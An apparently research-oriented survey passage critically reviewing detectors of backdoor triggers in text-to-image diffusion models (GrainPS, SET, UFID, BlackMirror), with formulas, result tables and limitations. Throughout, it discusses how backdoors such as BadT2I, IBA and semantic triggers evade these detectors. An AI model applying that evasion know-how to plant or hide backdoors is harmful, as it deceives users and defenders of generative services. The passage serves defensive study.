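GrainPS has more trouble with triggers of three or more words, since none of its pairs contains the whole trigger. It could still detect one if part of the phrase disturbs an object, but a careful attacker would train the backdoor to respond only to the complete phrase. Xu and colleagues did not test sentence triggers or any version of BadT2I. BadT2I poses a further difficulty because it retrains the U-Net, so the backdoor could depend on layers other than the ones that produce keys and values, and GrainPS doesn't examine those other layers.

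When the trigger is a sentence structure, as in IBA, splitting the prompt into pairs removes the trigger before the test begins. NaviT2I masks a word and keeps the rest of the sentence, so the masking might disrupt the structure and reveal the backdoor. But if masking almost any word does this, there is again no outlier. Neither detector's developers tested it on IBA, so it is unclear how much of the signal would remain.

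Triggers based on meaning are a more serious problem because different wordings can activate the same backdoor. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that such an attack lowered the detection rates of T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I to between 2% and 25.8%, while the backdoor worked every time.

GrainPS also depends on finding an object word. A prompt such as "dreamy, surreal, melancholic" has none, so there are no pairs to test, and the program would have to accept the prompt unchecked or use another detector. The same could happen if the part-of-speech tagger makes a mistake. Real users often write prompts as lists of styles and qualities, so these cases may be more common than in tests with MS-COCO captions, which describe the objects in a photograph.

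## Detecting triggers by scaling the model's cross-attention

FTT, CDA and DAA read a model's attention maps without changing them. SET, the detector in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (April 2026), makes the model's attention stronger or weaker and records how much the output of its cross-attention layers changes. It flags a prompt if the pattern of changes is unlike those of a reference set of benign prompts.

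*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced a similar test for image classifiers. It multiplied all of an image's pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 and counted how often the classifier still gave the original label. Triggered images usually kept their label, while benign ones often lost it. That test relies on trigger dominance, and text-to-image models don't output labels. SET therefore measures the size of the internal change and doesn't assume that a trigger makes it smaller.

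### What scaling does to a prompt

SET multiplies the scores in a cross-attention layer by a factor $\lambda$ before softmax turns them into weights:

$$R^{\lambda}=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\lambda\,\frac{QK^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

With $\lambda=1$, this is the layer's normal output. At the position from the first section, "cat", "people" and "walking" had scores of 3, 1 and 0, which gave them weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. With $\lambda=0.2$, the weights become 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, so "people" and "walking" affect the output much more. With $\lambda=7$, "cat" gets almost all the weight.

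SET uses the factors 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20 and probes the first five denoising steps. It records outputs from the cross-attention layers that work on a 16 by 16 grid, in the half of the U-Net that shrinks the image (the "down" blocks) and the half that enlarges it again (the "up" blocks). It also scales self-attention, in which image positions exchange information with one another, because this spreads the disturbance further. For each factor $\lambda$, step $t$ and layer $\ell$, it computes the mean squared difference from the normal output:

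$$\delta_{t,\ell,\lambda}(x)=\mathrm{MSE}\big(R^{\lambda}_{t,\ell}(x),\,R_{t,\ell}(x)\big)$$

That gives 25 numbers per layer. Concatenating them in a fixed order gives the prompt's feature vector $f(x)$. The computation takes six passes through the U-Net at each step, one normal and five scaled, or 30 in total.

### Why a trigger might change the response

The developers plotted these responses for Rickrolling and IBA, and triggered and benign prompts followed clearly different curves in both. They use a small case to show what can cause such a difference. Suppose there are only two tokens, with scores $a$ and $b$, weights $p_1$ and $p_2$, and single numbers $v_1$ and $v_2$ as their values. For a small change in $\lambda$ around 1, the output changes at the rate

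$$\frac{dR^\lambda}{d\lambda}=p_1p_2\,(a-b)(v_1-v_2)$$

If two tokens have scores of 1 and 0 and values of 1 and 0, the rate is about 0.20. Raising the first score to 5 lowers the rate to about 0.03, because the first token then already has over 99% of the weight and can gain little more. If the two values are equal, the rate is zero, since shifting weight between them has no effect. A trigger could therefore weaken the response by taking nearly all the attention, or strengthen it by giving one token an unusual value.

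The paper generalises this in a theorem. For a given step and layer, let $\bar D_c(\lambda)$ be the average squared change for a class of prompts $c$, either benign or triggered. Close to $\lambda=1$,

$$\bar D_c(\lambda)\approx\Gamma_c\,(\lambda-1)^2$$

where $\Gamma_c$ is the average squared sensitivity of that class. If $\Gamma_c$ differs between benign and triggered prompts, so do their average curves near 1.

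The theorem is weak support for the detector because it assumes the difference in sensitivity rather than deriving it from the presence of a backdoor. The same statement would hold for prompts about cats and prompts about cars. Two classes can also differ on average and still overlap heavily. The result is also local, while SET's scaling factors range from 0.2 to 20. The developers acknowledge this point and treat the large factors as a practical way to amplify the difference. The useful part of the theorem is that the sign of the difference can vary between attacks, which is a good reason not to flag prompts simply for a high or low response.

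### A boundary around benign responses

SET instead learns what benign responses look like from a reference set of benign prompts (1,000 by default) and measures how far a prompt's response is from them. It first standardises each entry of $f(x)$ by subtracting the entry's mean over the reference set and dividing by its standard deviation, so that entries with large values don't dominate the others.

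A small neural network, the encoder $g_\theta$, then compresses the standardised vector $\tilde f(x)$ into a short list of numbers, $z(x)$. It processes each layer's numbers separately, takes the mean and standard deviation of the results across layers, and computes $z(x)$ from these. Before training the encoder, SET averages $z(x)$ over all the reference prompts, drops the few prompts farthest from this average, and averages the rest to get a fixed centre $c$.

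Training pulls the benign prompts towards $c$ and draws a sphere of radius $R$ around most of them. The objective comes from Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*:

$$\min_{\theta,R}\; R^2+\frac{1}{\nu N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\Big(0,\ \lVert g_\theta(\tilde f(x_i))-c\rVert^2-R^2\Big)$$

The first term keeps the sphere small, and the second penalises each of the $N$ reference prompts that falls outside it. The number $\nu$ sets the balance between them. Suppose $\nu$ is 0.05 and $N$ is 1,000, so that $\nu N$ is 50. Raising $R^2$ slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the penalty for each prompt outside by 1/50 of that amount. The total falls as long as more than 50 prompts are outside, so the sphere stops growing when about 5% of the reference set remains outside.

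A new prompt gets the score $s(x)=\lVert z(x)-c\rVert^2$, and SET flags it if $s(x)>R^2$. SET learns the radius $R$ from data, so users don't set the threshold by hand, but they must still choose $\nu$, which largely determines the false-positive rate on prompts like those in the reference set.

This kind of training can also fail completely. Ruff and colleagues showed that a network can reach a perfect score by sending every input to the centre, which shrinks the sphere to nothing and leaves no differences in distance to tell inputs apart. Fixing the centre in advance, as SET does, prevents one cause of this failure, but bias terms, which are constants added inside the network's layers, can still allow it.

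### Results on five attacks

The main test used Stable Diffusion v1.4 and captions from MS-COCO. The last column shows the best AUC among six other detectors that the developers ran on the same prompts.

| Attack | SET accuracy | SET AUC | Best other AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 97.9% | 0.996 | 0.999 (FTT, CDA, NaviT2I) |
| VillanDiffusion | 96.9% | 0.996 | 0.999 (UFID) |
| BadT2I | 99.3% | 0.999 | 0.999 (NaviT2I) |
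| EvilEdit | 65.1% | 0.834 | 0.791 (DAA-I) |
| IBA | 64.9% | 0.929 | 0.783 (DAA-S) |
| Average | 84.8% | 0.951 | 0.860 (DAA-S) |

SET's advantage comes from EvilEdit and IBA, the attacks that detectors based on undisturbed attention handle worst. On IBA, FTT had an AUC of 0.409 and CDA one of 0.055. An AUC that close to zero means that CDA's scores separated triggered from benign prompts well but in the wrong direction, rating almost every triggered prompt as less suspicious than the benign ones. SET avoids this mistake by measuring distance from normal in any direction, so it is unclear how much of its success comes from scaling and how much from its model of benign prompts. Training the same encoder on CDA's undisturbed features would help to answer this, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

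The accuracy figures are much less impressive than the AUCs. With equal numbers of triggered and benign prompts, an accuracy of 64.9% means recall exceeds the false-positive rate by only about 30 percentage points. In the first three tests, the accuracy implies that SET flagged at most about 6% of benign prompts. If the rate was similar for IBA and EvilEdit, SET detected only about a third of their triggered prompts. DAA-I was more accurate on EvilEdit, at 73.1%. As with DAA on IBA, the scores partly separate triggered from benign prompts, but the boundary is in the wrong place.

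EvilEdit may be hard for SET to detect because the attack gives "beautiful cat" roughly the same keys and values as "zebra". Scaling the attention for a prompt containing "beautiful cat" should then produce much the same response as for a benign prompt about a zebra.

The tests don't rule out other explanations for the good scores. All the triggered EvilEdit prompts mentioned cats, while the benign ones were random captions, so SET could have scored better partly by reacting to cats. IBA has a similar problem, because its trigger is an unusual word order. Wang and colleagues give the example "The child at table drew on big paper", for which the benign version is "The child drew on big paper at table". A detector fitted to ordinary captions might flag the triggered sentence for its syntax even in a clean model. Running the IBA prompts through a clean model would show whether this happens.

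The scores of the other detectors also differ enormously from those in earlier tests:

| Detector and attack | AUC in SET's test | AUC in earlier tests |
|---|---|---|
| CDA on BadT2I | 0.998 | 0.503 (Wang and colleagues), 0.621 (Zhai and colleagues) |
| DAA-S on BadT2I | 0.973 | 0.613 (Wang and colleagues) |
| FTT on IBA | 0.409 | 0.941 (Wang and colleagues) |
| CDA on IBA | 0.055 | 0.815 (Wang and colleagues) |
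| NaviT2I on EvilEdit | 0.708 | 0.855 (Zhai and colleagues) |

Some of this has to do with the prompts and the kind of backdoor. Wang and colleagues used BadT2I to swap objects, for instance, while Zhai and colleagues used it to paste patches. CDA, DAA-S and NaviT2I all exceed 0.97 on BadT2I, so that backdoor was probably easy to detect in this set-up, and SET's 0.999 is not very impressive.

For IBA, the attacker's choice of target may matter a lot. A backdoor that replaces the whole prompt inside the text encoder gives nearly the same embeddings for every triggered prompt. A detector will tend to give them all similar scores, and whether those scores look suspicious depends on how the target prompt compares with ordinary prompts. This would explain how FTT can go from 0.941 to 0.409 on the same attack. It would also mean that SET's 0.929 might not hold for a different target.

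### Sensitivity to the settings

The developers changed one setting at a time and reported the average AUC over the five attacks:

| Change from the default | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.951 |
| All layers instead of the down and up blocks | 0.647 |
| No scaling of self-attention | 0.338 |
| Only factors below 1 | 0.343 |
| Only factors above 1 | 0.776 |
| Scaling after the softmax instead of before it | 0.457 |
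| 600 benign prompts | 0.378 |
| 800 benign prompts | 0.618 |
| 1,200 benign prompts | 0.445 |
| 1,500 benign prompts | 0.701 |

Some of these drops make sense. Scaling after the softmax multiplies a layer's whole output by $\lambda$, so for that layer alone the squared change is $(\lambda-1)^2$ times the output's mean square. All five values of $\lambda$ therefore give essentially the same information, and none of it concerns how the softmax divides attention among tokens.

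The effect of the reference set is much harder to explain. Adding 200 benign prompts to the default 1,000 cut the AUC from 0.951 to worse than guessing, and adding another 300 brought it partway back. The developers suggest that more prompts add variety and so enlarge the benign region, but a larger radius alone doesn't change how prompts rank by distance, and AUC depends only on that ranking. The encoder must have learned something quite different each time. Using steps other than the first five didn't help, giving AUCs between 0.143 and 0.683.

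Most likely, either training is unstable or the default settings happen to suit these five attacks. Repeating the default run with different random starts and different sets of 1,000 prompts would show whether 0.951 is typical. Until then, the figure is best read as what SET can achieve with well-chosen settings.

The experiments also don't test SET against an attack designed to evade it. An attacker who controls the weights could train a backdoor so that triggered prompts respond to scaling the way benign prompts do, much like the attempts to evade NaviT2I and TNC-Detect.

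### What fitting to benign prompts buys and costs

SET fits its encoder and boundary to benign prompts alone, so a defender doesn't need any examples of triggers, whereas CDA needs labelled triggered prompts to train its classifier. SET can in principle also react to a new kind of backdoor, provided that the backdoor makes the response unusual. The advantage of not needing triggers is limited, though, because the ablations compare settings by AUC, which can't be computed without triggered prompts. A defender with only benign prompts couldn't have discovered that fitting SET to 1,000 of them works but fitting it to 1,200 doesn't.

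The drawback is that a prompt can be unusual without carrying a trigger. *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (2023) explains that a detector that flags anything sufficiently different from its training data could wrongly flag all the normal samples from a changed source. Features that merely correlate with being normal are a particular danger. SET might flag a benign prompt that only lists moods and styles just because it reads nothing like an MS-COCO caption.

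The paper doesn't test this, because it uses MS-COCO throughout. Evidence from other fields suggests the problem could be serious. In image defect detection, conventional anomaly detectors often get much worse when conditions such as lighting or background change, according to *NFAD* (2026). Guo and colleagues found a milder version in their scaling test, where benign images of some classes kept their labels unusually often and so looked triggered. They reduced the problem by collecting a few benign images of each class and adjusting the scores with each class's mean and standard deviation.

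An operator could try something similar with SET by building the reference set from the service's own prompts, perhaps with separate sets for captions and for lists of styles. Real traffic might include some triggered prompts, but dropping the farthest prompts before fixing the centre offers some protection if there are only a few. The operator would also have to refit for each new model, because the reference responses come from the model under suspicion. The results changed considerably between 1,000 and 1,200 prompts from the same collection, so it would be unwise to rely on a new reference set without first testing it on a model with a known backdoor.

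## Generating several images from altered prompts

SET and the detectors before it need the model's weights or values from inside the generation process. *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is a black-box alternative. It adds random phrases to the prompt, generates an image from each version, and flags the prompt if the images are too alike.

### From one prompt to five images

UFID draws its additions from a pool of unrelated phrases, such as "Iron Man" and "Kitchen Dish Washer". For the prompt "a boat on a lake, oil painting", it works as follows:

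1. It picks four phrases at random and appends each to its own copy of the prompt, which gives "a boat on a lake, oil painting Iron Man" and three others.
2. It generates one image from the original prompt and one from each copy, five in all.
3. It runs the images through CLIP's image encoder and computes the cosine similarity of each of the ten possible pairs.
4. It combines the ten similarities into one score. If the score exceeds a threshold, it blocks the prompt. Otherwise the user receives the image from the original prompt.

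With a benign prompt, the additions should appear in the images, so one might show a superhero in the boat and another a kitchen on the shore. If the "o" in "boat" is a Cyrillic character that triggers a Rickrolling backdoor, all five images should instead match the attacker's prompt, which in Guan and colleagues' test was "a drawing of a bird with blue eyes".

Adding the phrases to the end of the prompt leaves a trigger intact if it is a character, word or phrase, but not necessarily if it is a sentence structure, as in IBA.

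*Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that different prompts often give similar layouts and colours when they start from the same noise. A defender who can choose the starting noise should therefore use different noise for each image, because shared noise would make benign images look more alike.

### The graph-density score

The score treats the images as points in a network and the similarity of two images as the weight of the line between them. Its name, graph density, comes from a measure of how closely connected a network is. The formula in the paper is

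$$DS=\frac{\sum_{m<n} S_c\big(f(y^m),\,f(y^n)\big)}{|M|\,(|M|-1)}$$

Here $|M|$ is the number of added phrases, $y^m$ is image number $m$, $f$ is the image encoder and $S_c$ is the cosine similarity. The condition $m<n$ means that the sum includes each pair once.

The table gives invented similarities for the boat prompt without a trigger. The last two phrases are also invented.

| | Iron Man | Kitchen Dish Washer | Snowy Mountain | Jazz Trumpet |
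|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Iron Man | | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Kitchen Dish Washer | | | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Snowy Mountain | | | | 0.63 |

The ten values add up to 6.60, so their average is 0.66. Suppose the similarities for the triggered prompt add up to 9.40, an average of 0.94. With four phrases, the formula divides by 4 × 3 = 12 instead of 10, so the scores are 0.55 and 0.78.

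The result is not a plain average because the sum counts each pair of images once, while the divisor, $|M|(|M|-1)$, would count each pair among $|M|$ images twice. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of images, describing a batch of $|M|+1$ images but a network with only $|M|$ points. With four phrases, five identical images would score 10/12, or 0.83. If the network had only four points, the score would be 6/12, or 0.5. With eight phrases and nine images, the maximum would be 36/56, or 0.64.

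This doesn't affect the AUC, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order. But it matters for the threshold, which Guan and colleagues calculate as a plain average. With a threshold of 0.80, the triggered prompt's average of 0.94 would raise an alarm, but its printed score of 0.78 would not.

A working program presumably uses the plain average. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured a UFID similarity of 0.94 for a VillanDiffusion trigger, a value the printed formula can't reach with four phrases.

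### The causal argument and the theorem

Guan and colleagues justify the method with a causal diagram. In normal generation, the input causes the image, so changing the input changes the image. They treat a backdoor attack as a confounder, or common cause, because it both puts the trigger into the input and ties the trigger to the target image. They argue that the link between trigger and target dominates the normal effect of the input, and that it remains when the rest of the input changes because the trigger is still there.

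"Confounder" is a loose term here. Hot weather is a confounder for ice cream sales and drownings because it increases both, so banning ice cream would not prevent drownings. But removing a trigger prevents the target image, so the trigger is a cause of that image. The argument depends on the claim that the rest of the input matters little. This claim is trigger dominance restated in causal terms, and a causal diagram adds no evidence for it.

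The paper also offers a theorem. It concerns unconditional models, for which UFID adds Gaussian noise to the starting noise instead of adding phrases to a prompt. The theorem treats the generated images as following a Gaussian distribution, with variance $\sigma_c$ for benign inputs and $\sigma_b$ for triggered ones. According to a preliminary result, multiplying the variance of the input by $\rho^2$ divides the variance of the images by $\rho^2$. The theorem then assumes that

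$$\sigma_c \ge \sigma_b+\rho^2$$

and concludes that the new variances, $\sigma'_c$ and $\sigma'_b$, differ by at least 1. The last step of the proof takes one line:

$$\sigma'_c-\sigma'_b=\frac{\sigma_c-\sigma_b}{\rho^2}\ge\frac{\rho^2}{\rho^2}=1$$

The theorem assumes that benign images vary more than triggered ones, and its conclusion is nearly the same statement. It also gives no reason to alter the input. For example, if the variances are 10 and 4 and $\rho^2$ is 2, the gap between them shrinks from 6 to 3.

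The proof uses $\rho^2=2$, which means the added noise is as strong as the starting noise. However, the version that Guan and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2025 multiplies the added noise by a small weight, such as 0.01. A weight of 0.01 raises the variance of the input only from 1 to 1.0001, so the images would hardly change, according to the paper's preliminary result.

None of this applies directly to text. Gaussian noise can't be added to a prompt, and adding "Iron Man" changes what the prompt describes. The evidence for UFID on text-to-image models therefore comes from experiments.

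The central assumption is also safer for unconditional models, where UFID's average AUC was 1.00 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and 0.99 on celebrity faces. UFID still reached an AUC of 0.98 on a CIFAR-10 backdoor that produced varied pictures of horses instead of a single target. A benign input to that model can produce a picture from any of the ten categories, so a batch of only horses is unusual. In a text-to-image model, the prompt already narrows the subject, so a benign prompt about a horse also gives a batch of horses.

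### A threshold from unrelated prompts

To set the threshold, Guan and colleagues generate one image from each of 20 benign prompts. They average each image's similarity to the other 19 and use the highest of the 20 averages as the threshold. If the averages range from 0.55 to 0.74, for example, UFID flags any prompt that scores above 0.74.

This requires no triggered prompts, but it compares a score measuring how alike the images from variations of *one* prompt are with a threshold based on how alike the images from *different* prompts are. The five pictures based on the boat prompt will usually share a boat, a lake and the look of an oil painting, so a benign prompt can exceed the threshold just because its subject stays the same. Using the highest average instead of a typical one leaves some margin, but that margin may be too small.

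The choice of benign prompts affects how serious this problem is. Guan and colleagues tested UFID on descriptions of celebrity portraits and captions of Pokémon characters. Images from different prompts in such narrow collections look alike, which raises the threshold. Twenty prompts from a public image service might include requests for a street, a pizza, a dragon and a company logo. Their images would have less in common, so the threshold would be lower, but the images from variations of any one prompt would be as similar as before. This may be one reason UFID wrongly flagged about half of the benign prompts in Li and colleagues' test, which used more varied captions.

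The threshold also depends heavily on the single prompt with the highest average. Guan and colleagues found that the threshold rose as they used more benign prompts. Detection became more stable at first, then slightly worse with very large numbers of them. They suggest that the extra prompts add noise. A simpler explanation is that the highest value in a sample tends to rise as the sample grows, so the threshold may eventually become too high to detect some triggers.

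A defender could avoid the mismatch by running the whole procedure on benign prompts and choosing a threshold that only 5% of them exceed. This would take five images per prompt instead of one, and 20 prompts would be too few to estimate that threshold well. With 200 prompts, the defender would need to generate 1,000 images, but only once for each model.

### Benign prompts with little variety

Even a threshold set this way would not help with benign prompts whose variations naturally produce similar images. Diffusion models memorise some of their training images, and *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* found that a memorised prompt produces the same image whatever the starting noise. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) identified prompts that produce nearly identical images on Stable Diffusion v1.4, the model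 used in UFID's tests. The similarity scores for these prompts were clearly separate from those for normal prompts.

These studies varied the starting noise but did not add UFID's phrases to the prompts. An added phrase might be enough to stop the model from reproducing the memorised picture, so the number of false alarms caused by memorisation is unknown.

An added phrase is less likely to help when one concept in the prompt crowds the others out of the image. *Dominant vs. Dominated* (2025) compared prompts of this kind with 500 memorised prompts and with balanced ones, by how strongly the text affects the first noise prediction. The prompts with a dominant concept fell between the other two groups. If the dominant concept also keeps "Iron Man" out of the picture, the images will match the pattern that UFID uses to identify a trigger.

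Long prompts are also a problem for UFID. Stable Diffusion's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, including the start and end markers, and programs commonly cut off the rest. If the user's prompt already fills this space, the added phrase is cut off too, and UFID generates five images from the same text. Even when the phrase fits, adding two words to a 60-word prompt may change the image very little.

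Some models also produce less variety than others. According to *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026), models trained to generate images in only a few steps can give very similar results for one prompt, even from different starting noise. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) write in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* that a lack of diversity is common in current text-to-image models. An operator who switches to a less varied model would need a new threshold. The gap between benign and triggered scores would also be smaller, because benign images would already be closer to the maximum similarity.

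### Results on Stable Diffusion v1.4

Guan and colleagues tested UFID against three attacks, including both versions of Rickrolling. They used 90% of each collection for training and took the test prompts from the other 10%. In the table, the first number in each cell is for the celebrity portraits and the second is for the Pokémon captions.

| Attack | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
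| VillanDiffusion | 92%, 91% | 95%, 93% | 0.96, 0.94 |
| Rickrolling, whole-prompt version | 87%, 83% | 84%, 85% | 0.90, 0.91 |
| Rickrolling, style or attribute version | 82%, 80% | 81%, 81% | 0.87, 0.87 |
| Personalization | 76%, 73% | 72%, 77% | 0.82, 0.81 |

The order broadly matches how much of the image each trigger controls. VillanDiffusion reproduces one fixed picture. The whole-prompt version of Rickrolling produces different pictures that fit the same description, so its images can vary a little more.

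Detection results for Personalization are better than its label as a class-specific backdoor would suggest. If the same dog appears in all five images, they will be more alike than five images of different dogs. The attack may also override more of the scene than just the target object, as it did in Lin and colleagues' test.

If each test had equal numbers of triggered and benign prompts, the precision and recall imply that UFID flagged 8% to 9% of benign prompts in the VillanDiffusion tests and 23% to 28% in the Personalization tests. The higher rates would be a serious problem for a public service, even if its users' prompts were as uniform as the test prompts.

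### The image encoder and the number of images

The encoder determines which differences between images count. Guan and colleagues tried nine encoders on the Pokémon prompts, from three families:

| Encoder family | AUC on VillanDiffusion | AUC on Rickrolling |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (four versions) | 0.90 to 0.97 | 0.89 to 0.94 |
| DINOv2 (three versions) | 0.90 to 0.92 | 0.84 to 0.87 |
| ImageNet classifier (two versions) | 0.64 to 0.68 | 0.66 to 0.68 |

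The paper concludes that UFID works well with different encoders, but for text-to-image models it does so only with CLIP and DINOv2. The ImageNet encoders had an AUC of at least 0.98 on the CIFAR-10 tests, so their weaker results on text-to-image models may be due to the images. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs in 1,000 categories, and an encoder trained to tell those categories apart may miss the differences between Pokémon drawings.

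CLIP's RN50, a fairly small network, gave the best results in both columns, outperforming larger encoders and the CLIP version that UFID uses by default. A defender would have needed triggered prompts to discover this.

Guan and colleagues chose four added phrases because performance levelled off at about that number. Each additional phrase requires generating another complete image. Comparing images takes much less computation than generating them, although the number of pairs grows faster, from 10 with four phrases to 36 with eight.

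Generating more images makes the score more precise, because one unusually similar or different image has less influence on the average. But more images can't separate triggered from benign prompts if the true averages are the same for both.

### Triggered images as varied as benign ones

Guan and colleagues tested an attack designed to evade UFID. It made detection slightly worse, but the backdoor stopped producing its target image before it could evade UFID reliably. This is weak evidence that UFID would withstand such attacks on text-to-image models, because the test used TrojDiff, an attack on an unconditional model, with one fixed target image. In a text-to-image model, an attacker can create a backdoor that works while still producing varied images.

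BadT2I is an example. Guan and colleagues concede that UFID's performance is limited when an attack's images are as diverse as clean ones, and they cite BadT2I as such an attack. Li and colleagues later measured the average similarity of UFID's images on Stable Diffusion v1.5:

| Backdoor | Benign prompts | Triggered prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, fixed image | 0.817 | 0.945 | 0.128 |
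| Rickrolling, whole-prompt version | 0.799 | 0.931 | 0.132 |
| BadT2I, dog becomes cat | 0.748 | 0.757 | 0.009 |
| BadT2I, pasted patch | 0.748 | 0.767 | 0.018 |
| BadT2I, black-and-white style | 0.748 | 0.764 | 0.016 |
| Rickrolling, black-and-white style | 0.799 | 0.806 | 0.007 |

The first two differences are large enough to detect, but the others are tiny. A BadT2I model should follow UFID's added phrases just as it follows the rest of a triggered prompt, so one image may show a cat beside Iron Man and another may show a cat in a kitchen. A patch or style gives all five images something in common, but CLIP's similarity score also reflects everything else in them.

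A different threshold wouldn't solve this. The benign average for the VillanDiffusion model, 0.817, is higher than all the triggered averages for BadT2I, so a threshold low enough to catch most BadT2I triggers would flag most benign prompts on the VillanDiffusion model. Adjusting the threshold for each model would help with that, but even on a single model, some benign prompts produce more varied images than others. These differences can easily hide a shift of 0.01 or 0.02.

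The result for Rickrolling's style version is harder to explain. It has the smallest difference in the table, yet Guan and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.87 for it. The two groups used different prompts, and possibly different target styles. A style that changes textures and shapes could make images more alike than one that only removes the colour. The narrow subject matter of the original tests may also have helped, but neither group ran the same backdoor on both kinds of prompts.

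UFID's main limitation is that it compares the images only with one another. If a prompt asks for a dog and all five images show a cat, the mismatch doesn't affect the score. Guan and colleagues suggest supplementing UFID with a measure of how well the images match the prompt.

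## Comparing the image with what the prompt asked for

Comparing the image with the prompt can reveal a backdoor even when the backdoor produces varied images, and it needs only black-box access. However, models without a backdoor also omit things mentioned in the prompt and add things that aren't.

### One similarity score for the whole prompt

Guan and colleagues added a simple test of this kind to UFID. CLIP's two encoders give a picture and a fitting caption similar embeddings, so the program can compare an image $y$ directly with its prompt $x$:

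$$\mathrm{Corre}(x,y)=-\langle \mathrm{CLIP}(y),\,\mathrm{CLIP}(x)\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which equals the cosine similarity when both embeddings have length 1. The minus sign makes the score higher when the match is poor, so a higher score means a more suspicious prompt.

Their example is a BadT2I backdoor that draws a bicycle when the prompt contains both the word "motorbike" and an invisible character. The graph density hardly changes, but a bicycle should match the prompt less well than a motorbike would. If the similarity drops from 0.32 to 0.28, for example, the Corre score rises from −0.32 to −0.28.

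The final score is Corre plus the product of the graph density and $|M|-1$. Guan and colleagues used ChatGPT to write 100 prompts for each type of BadT2I backdoor, then added the trigger to a copy of each. The AUC was 0.90 for patches, 0.94 for swapped objects and 0.86 for styles.

These AUCs are for the combined score. The paper gives no AUC for either part alone, so the contribution of the CLIP comparison is unclear. Li and colleagues measured the average CLIP similarity separately on Stable Diffusion v1.5:

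| Backdoor | Benign prompts | Triggered prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization, dog becomes cat | 0.316 | 0.213 | 0.103 |
| VillanDiffusion, fixed image | 0.292 | 0.198 | 0.094 |
| Rickrolling, whole-prompt version | 0.318 | 0.251 | 0.068 |
| EvilEdit, dog becomes cat | 0.317 | 0.277 | 0.040 |
| Rickrolling, black-and-white style | 0.320 | 0.292 | 0.028 |
| BadT2I, dog becomes cat | 0.321 | 0.305 | 0.016 |
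| BadT2I, black-and-white style | 0.321 | 0.319 | 0.002 |
| BadT2I, pasted patch | 0.321 | 0.320 | 0.000 |

The patch barely changes the CLIP similarity score, since the rest of the picture still fits the prompt. The CLIP comparison therefore probably contributes little to the AUC of 0.90 for patches, unless the patch in Guan and colleagues' test clashed more with the prompts. When Li and colleagues used CLIP similarity alone as a detector, it flagged 44% of the prompts with a patch trigger and 50% of the benign ones, which is no better than guessing.

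A single score for the whole prompt is imprecise in other settings too. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) compared automatic checks with human judgments of 1,200 images. On prompts that specified a number of objects, a program that detected and counted the objects matched the human judgments 22 percentage points more often than CLIP similarity did.

### Listing what the prompt requests and what the image shows

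BlackMirror, which Li and colleagues published in March 2026, compares individual elements instead of whole images. It relies on the observations that a backdoor trigger makes some part of the image deviate from the prompt, and that this deviation persists when other parts of the prompt change. Unlike UFID, BlackMirror needs only one element of the image to stay the same.

The first stage, MirrorMatch, finds the deviations. One of the paper's test prompts for EvilEdit is "A beautiful cat lies down next to a backpack", where "beautiful cat" triggers a zebra. Suppose the model draws a zebra and a backpack, with a tree behind them:

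1. A language model, Qwen-8B, lists the objects in the prompt: cat and backpack.
2. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answers questions about images, lists the objects in the picture five times. BlackMirror keeps those that appear in at least three of the lists: zebra, backpack and tree.
3. The language model compares the two sets and decides which names refer to the same thing.

With $O_{\text{ins}}$ as the objects in the prompt (the instruction) and $O_{\text{res}}$ as those in the image (the response), the comparison gives three groups:

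$$O_{\text{safe}}=O_{\text{ins}}\cap O_{\text{res}},\qquad O_{\text{new}}=O_{\text{res}}\setminus O_{\text{safe}},\qquad O_{\text{lost}}=O_{\text{ins}}\setminus O_{\text{safe}}$$

Objects that appear in only the prompt or only the image are suspicious. Here, these are the cat, which is missing from the image, and the zebra and the tree, which are not in the prompt. The backpack is safe because it is in both.

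Listing the objects several times takes extra computation but removes stray background items that the next stage would otherwise have to check. In tests on swapped objects, it lowered the false-positive rate by about 5% on average and saved about four seconds per prompt.

### Checking that a deviation persists

The second stage, MirrorVerify, tests whether the deviations are accidental. It randomly removes safe objects from the prompt to create variants, such as "A beautiful cat lies down", and generates five new images from them. For each image, the vision-language model then answers a question such as "Does this image contain a zebra?" about every suspicious object.

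BlackMirror reads the model's confidence from its logits, the raw scores it gives to the possible answers "yes" and "no". For object $o$ in image $i$, the probability of "yes" is

$$s^{(i)}(o)=\frac{e^{\,l_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{\,l_{\text{yes}}}+e^{\,l_{\text{no}}}}$$

For a new object, the stability score is the average of $s^{(i)}(o)$ over the five images. For a lost object, it is the average of $1-s^{(i)}(o)$, because the score measures whether the object stays absent. BlackMirror flags the prompt if any suspicious object's score exceeds 0.999. The logits behind these scores come from the defender's own vision-language model, so the method still needs only black-box access to the image generator.

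If the zebra scores 0.9998 in all five images, the prompt is flagged. If the tree scores 0.99 in two images and 0.01 in the other three, it averages about 0.40, which would not be enough on its own to flag the prompt.

The threshold is strict enough that four scores of 1 and one of 0.99 fall short, because they average 0.998. The same deviation must therefore be almost certain in all five images, and a trigger that fails in just one can escape detection.

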